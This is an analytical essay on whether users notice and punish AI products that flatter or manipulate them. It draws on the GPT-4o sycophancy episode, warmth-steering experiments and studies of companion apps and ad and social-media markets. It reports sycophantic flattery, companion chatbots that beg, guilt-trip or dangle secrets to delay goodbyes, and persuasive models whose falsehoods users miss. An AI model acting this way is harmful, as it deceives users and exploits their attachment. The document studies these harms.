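According to OpenAI's later account, the rollout of the sycophantic GPT-4o update began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each chat, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the update in its original form for three or four days.

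OpenAI's usual checks had not stopped the release. OpenAI wrote that its automated behavior tests had generally looked good, and that none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Expert testers had not flagged sycophancy either, partly because some were more concerned about tone and style. The A/B test that had made the update look popular measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use.

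*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter account of the episode, reports that ordinary users complained about how obsequious GPT-4o had become. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so nobody had told users to look for a difference. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up.

Scale may be one reason users approved of the model in a test and then complained about it days later. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one person in 10,000 complained, the company would have received 50,000 complaints, while a test group of 10,000 would have produced one. Averaging quick ratings also hides strong objections from a few people. Public complaints made such objections visible, since anyone could post an absurd reply for others to recognize.

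The episode is good evidence that users can catch sudden, conspicuous flattery. They could see it in the text and remembered how the model had talked the week before, so they didn't have to know whether its advice was any good. Milder flattery is easier to miss. Most of the praise the project manager received was unremarkable, and the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' behavior far more often than human advisers did, without any sudden change to alert users.

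OpenAI's response was also the kind of repair Christiano expects to work for a while. The company said it would treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests looked good, add tests for sycophancy, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But users had already noticed the sycophancy that the new tests were meant to detect.

### The demand to bring GPT-4o back

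In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that accounts lost the old models without notice as soon as they received the new one. Users protested, and on August 8 Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12, all paying users had GPT-4o in their model menu.

Goldman (2025) wrote in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users mourned models that had served them as therapists and friends. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, others objected that GPT-5 disrupted their work routines by automatically choosing between versions, and some said they had canceled their subscriptions. Altman maintained that the new model was meant to surpass GPT-4o in every way.

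OpenAI kept GPT-4o for another six months. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to a newer model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. It planned to retire GPT-4o because these changes were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retirement took place on February 13. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were again protesting, partly because they found the replacement cold.

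The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred the old model, because only paying users could select GPT-4o, and they had to pick it over the default. If the percentage refers to a total near the 500 million weekly users of the previous April, it still represents about half a million people.

The market worked in that customers objected and the company changed course in about a day. But customers demanded a warmer model, so market pressure can reward flattery as well as punish it. Their demand doesn't show that they wanted empty satisfaction, because the GPT-4o that returned was not the April version, people who had built creative work around it had lost something useful, and the experts in *When AI Gives Advice* also rated its advice above GPT-5's. Nobody measured whether the people who asked for it back were better off with it.

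The episode is also weak evidence about switching between companies. Some people said they had canceled, but OpenAI gave no figure for how many did, and a complaint on Reddit doesn't show whether the person moved to a rival or soon came back. The users who protested loudest wanted an older product from the same company. GPT-5 changed in quality, manner and convenience at once, so even an accurate count of cancellations would not show which change drove people away.

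### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

If warmth produces empty satisfaction, users may tire of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B that tried to varying degrees to build a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted invested in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers made these versions by adding a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, at strengths from −1 to +1.

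They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. For half of them, the model remembered earlier chats. Participants talked about either emotional subjects or government policy. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions' average lead (points) | Change in the lead over the month |
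|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2, not significant | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | Measured at the end |

The warm versions became less engaging by 0.17 points per session, and the cold ones became more engaging by 0.19. If both trends continued, the warm versions' remaining four-point lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions, or a little over two weeks. Kirk and colleagues conclude that first impressions, which developers commonly use in training, overstate how much people will like a warm model in the long run. This supports using delayed ratings. It also gives some support to the market argument, because users' opinions moved toward their steady judgment that the warm versions were no more helpful.

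But boredom with the warm versions isn't the same as detecting the difference, and the participants who enjoyed them less did not become more willing to give them up. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to continue it, and Kirk and colleagues found that the two diverged. Retention mostly measures wanting, so a company that used return visits to check whether its ratings were honest could take continued use as confirmation.

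Talking to a warm model for four weeks also had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. Participants felt slightly better right after talking to one, but this benefit shrank with repetition. Those who talked about emotional subjects ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took the place of something better, since people who had them were no worse off than a separate group who had chatted with the AI only once.

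The results on dependence need more caution. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to like the model less while wanting it more, as measured by their sadness at parting from it. Sadness rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would have shown this pattern by chance if the two changes were unrelated. For most people, liking and wanting moved together. The difference between versions is more informative. A warm model produced this pattern in about four more people per 100 than a cold one, and in about nine more when the conversations were also emotional. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. The trial also set their schedule, so it can't show how many would have gradually stopped using the model on their own.

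Users most liked the version steered halfway toward the warmest setting, and liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found them becoming warmer by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of 0.28, so developers who follow users' preferences can still make their models warmer before users object.

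### Apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps are a harder test because they earn money from the time people spend with them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side, and ended each conversation with a farewell. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases overall, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, the wellbeing app that Cachia and colleagues tested on students, never did. Flourish is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time, which fits the view that a company's aims shape how its product behaves.

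De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies that the apps had used. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read the same manipulative replies, or a different neutral one, attributed to a fictional company, and rated how likely they would be to stop using its app.

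| Reply to the farewell | Time spent after it (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too early to go | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 70 |

People reacted badly when a chatbot was coercive or needy, and they were much more willing to warn others about the app. Some participants did so unprompted. One posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit, where other users called their own chatbots clingy and possessive. Staying longer was not a sign of satisfaction. Among the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only to be polite.

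The reply that hinted at a secret kept people in the conversation longest. Participants recognized it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but were not detectably more likely to quit or to warn anyone. They stayed because they were curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint enjoyed the conversation no more than those who got a plain goodbye. The hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after 15 minutes, so its effect didn't depend on a relationship built up over time.

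An app that tried all five replies and kept the one with the best results would settle on the one users are least likely to punish. This doesn't require a very capable model, since the hint is a single sentence. However, the backlash figures come from people imagining a one-line exchange, and the twentieth empty hint might annoy a real user enough to quit. De Freitas and colleagues mention that many companion apps lose a large share of their users over time, though people may leave for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

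### How people learned to ignore Google's ads

The best field evidence that users can correct a company comes from search advertising. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google described how they measured whether people who saw many ads, or poor ones, gradually stopped clicking on ads. They called this *ads blindness*, and the opposite change *ads sightedness*.

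An ordinary A/B test can't separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing different ads. The team added a second stage in which both groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned in the first stage. The first stage usually lasted about three months. To follow the learning as it happened, the team also compared people who had seen the new ads for weeks with people who saw them for only a day.

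People's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then leveled off. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), a conference paper on the same work, traced the change to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages the ads led to. Google responded in 2011 by giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click in the auction that decides which ads appear. Short tests might have favored more ads, but over two years Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, and the team reported that this was good for both users and the business.

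This is close to what the market argument predicts. Users' falling interest in ads reduced Google's income, and the company found the cause and improved the product without users needing to complain or switch to another search engine. The account is Google's own, and Google measured clicks instead of how well people's searches turned out, but a firm has little reason to halve its mobile ads unless it believes the result.

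The correction was possible partly because a person who clicks on a misleading ad sees the bad page within seconds and gets many chances to learn. Google also loses revenue when people stop clicking. If the project manager learns to discount her assistant's praise, she may still pay the same subscription, and she changes careers too rarely to learn much from the results. Google needed experiments lasting months to see the effect, while Meta tested each version of its chat characters for seven days.

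Activity can rise even as a product gets worse. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which the heaviest ad load lowered daily engagement by about 2%, a loss that grew from day to day. Yet people in that group made about 3% more searches than those who saw the usual number of ads, perhaps because they had to search again to find what they wanted. An assistant that gave incomplete answers could likewise lead people to send more messages, which a company that counted messages would see as an improvement.

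### Products that people keep using anyway

The main evidence against relying on users to leave comes from social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher wellbeing. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less and valued access to it less.

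These users could have quit at any time, but many seem to have learned how Facebook affected them only after researchers got them to stop. The market argument assumes that people notice a problem before they leave. Someone who consults an assistant every day also has no recent experience of life without it for comparison. Allcott and colleagues note, however, that even the lower valuations implied substantial benefits from Facebook. Wellbeing was also self-reported, and those who took a break knew they had.

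People can also understand that a product makes them worse off and keep using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. The standard method asks how much money a person would need to give up access while everyone else keeps theirs, and by that measure the platforms benefited their users. But people who leave while their friends stay are left out. When the study counted this cost to non-users, the estimated benefit became a loss. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), defines a product market trap as a product that many people feel pressured to use because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. Brookings (2026) reports that almost all the users in the sample would pay to keep access, and that many students also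 wished the platforms didn't exist.

For the market argument, this means that loyal, paying customers are not proof of real satisfaction. The point applies less directly to assistants, since a chat about a career change doesn't lose its value when a friend uses a rival product. But a student may feel that she has to use an assistant because her classmates do, and a freelancer may worry that clients expect AI-assisted speed. In neither case does an assistant influence anyone's judgment, so any loss would not be empty satisfaction in the strict sense, but the pressure would still keep people paying for something that left them worse off.

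### Where detection is fast, slow or absent

Whether deceiving a repeat customer is profitable depends on how often users detect the deception, which requires them to notice the problem and act on it. The evidence is uneven across tasks, and the judgments in this table are rough.

| What goes wrong | When users notice | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A script fails | Within minutes | Ask again or try another tool |
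| An assistant suddenly starts to flatter | Within days | Complain |
| Warmth loses its appeal | Partly, within weeks | Rate it lower but grow more attached |
| A companion hints at a secret to delay a goodbye | At once | Stay longer |
| A coding tool slows its user down | Not by the end of METR's trial | Credit the tool with saving time |
| Personal advice brings no lasting benefit | Not within three weeks | Credit the advice |

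The monthly detection rate is the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of acting after noticing. Suppose half of an app's users notice a manipulative habit each month. If a fifth of them leave over it, the rate is 10%. If only one in 50 leaves, the rate is 1%, and the habit needs only a tenth as much extra profit to be worthwhile. An app can therefore profit from a manipulative habit that its users notice, as long as few of them leave over it.

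Complaints can lead a company to fix a product before many users leave. OpenAI reversed its April update before it could have lost much revenue, because it cared about its reputation and had a better version ready. Its users supplied information as well as pressure. The market argument is therefore stronger for visible faults than the repeat-custom model implies, but users have to know what to complain about, and the project manager may never find out that her assistant should have asked about her savings.

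Persuasion probably slows detection most where users depend on the assistant to tell them whether its work is good. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers after the model had been trained on approval, and people who talked with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders could barely tell when a claim was false. Persuasion is less able to hide faults that users can see for themselves. The flattery in OpenAI's April update was so clumsy that users noticed it. A more capable assistant could learn to flatter people without their noticing.

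Attachment may also delay action after a user has noticed a problem. Kirk and colleagues' participants became sadder about parting from a model as they enjoyed it less, and people who spent five days with Akbulut and colleagues' assistant became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. None of these studies measured whether users took longer to leave a more persuasive assistant than a less persuasive one. There is better evidence that persuasion makes errors harder to spot in a conversation than that it keeps people from discovering, months later, that their lives have not improved.
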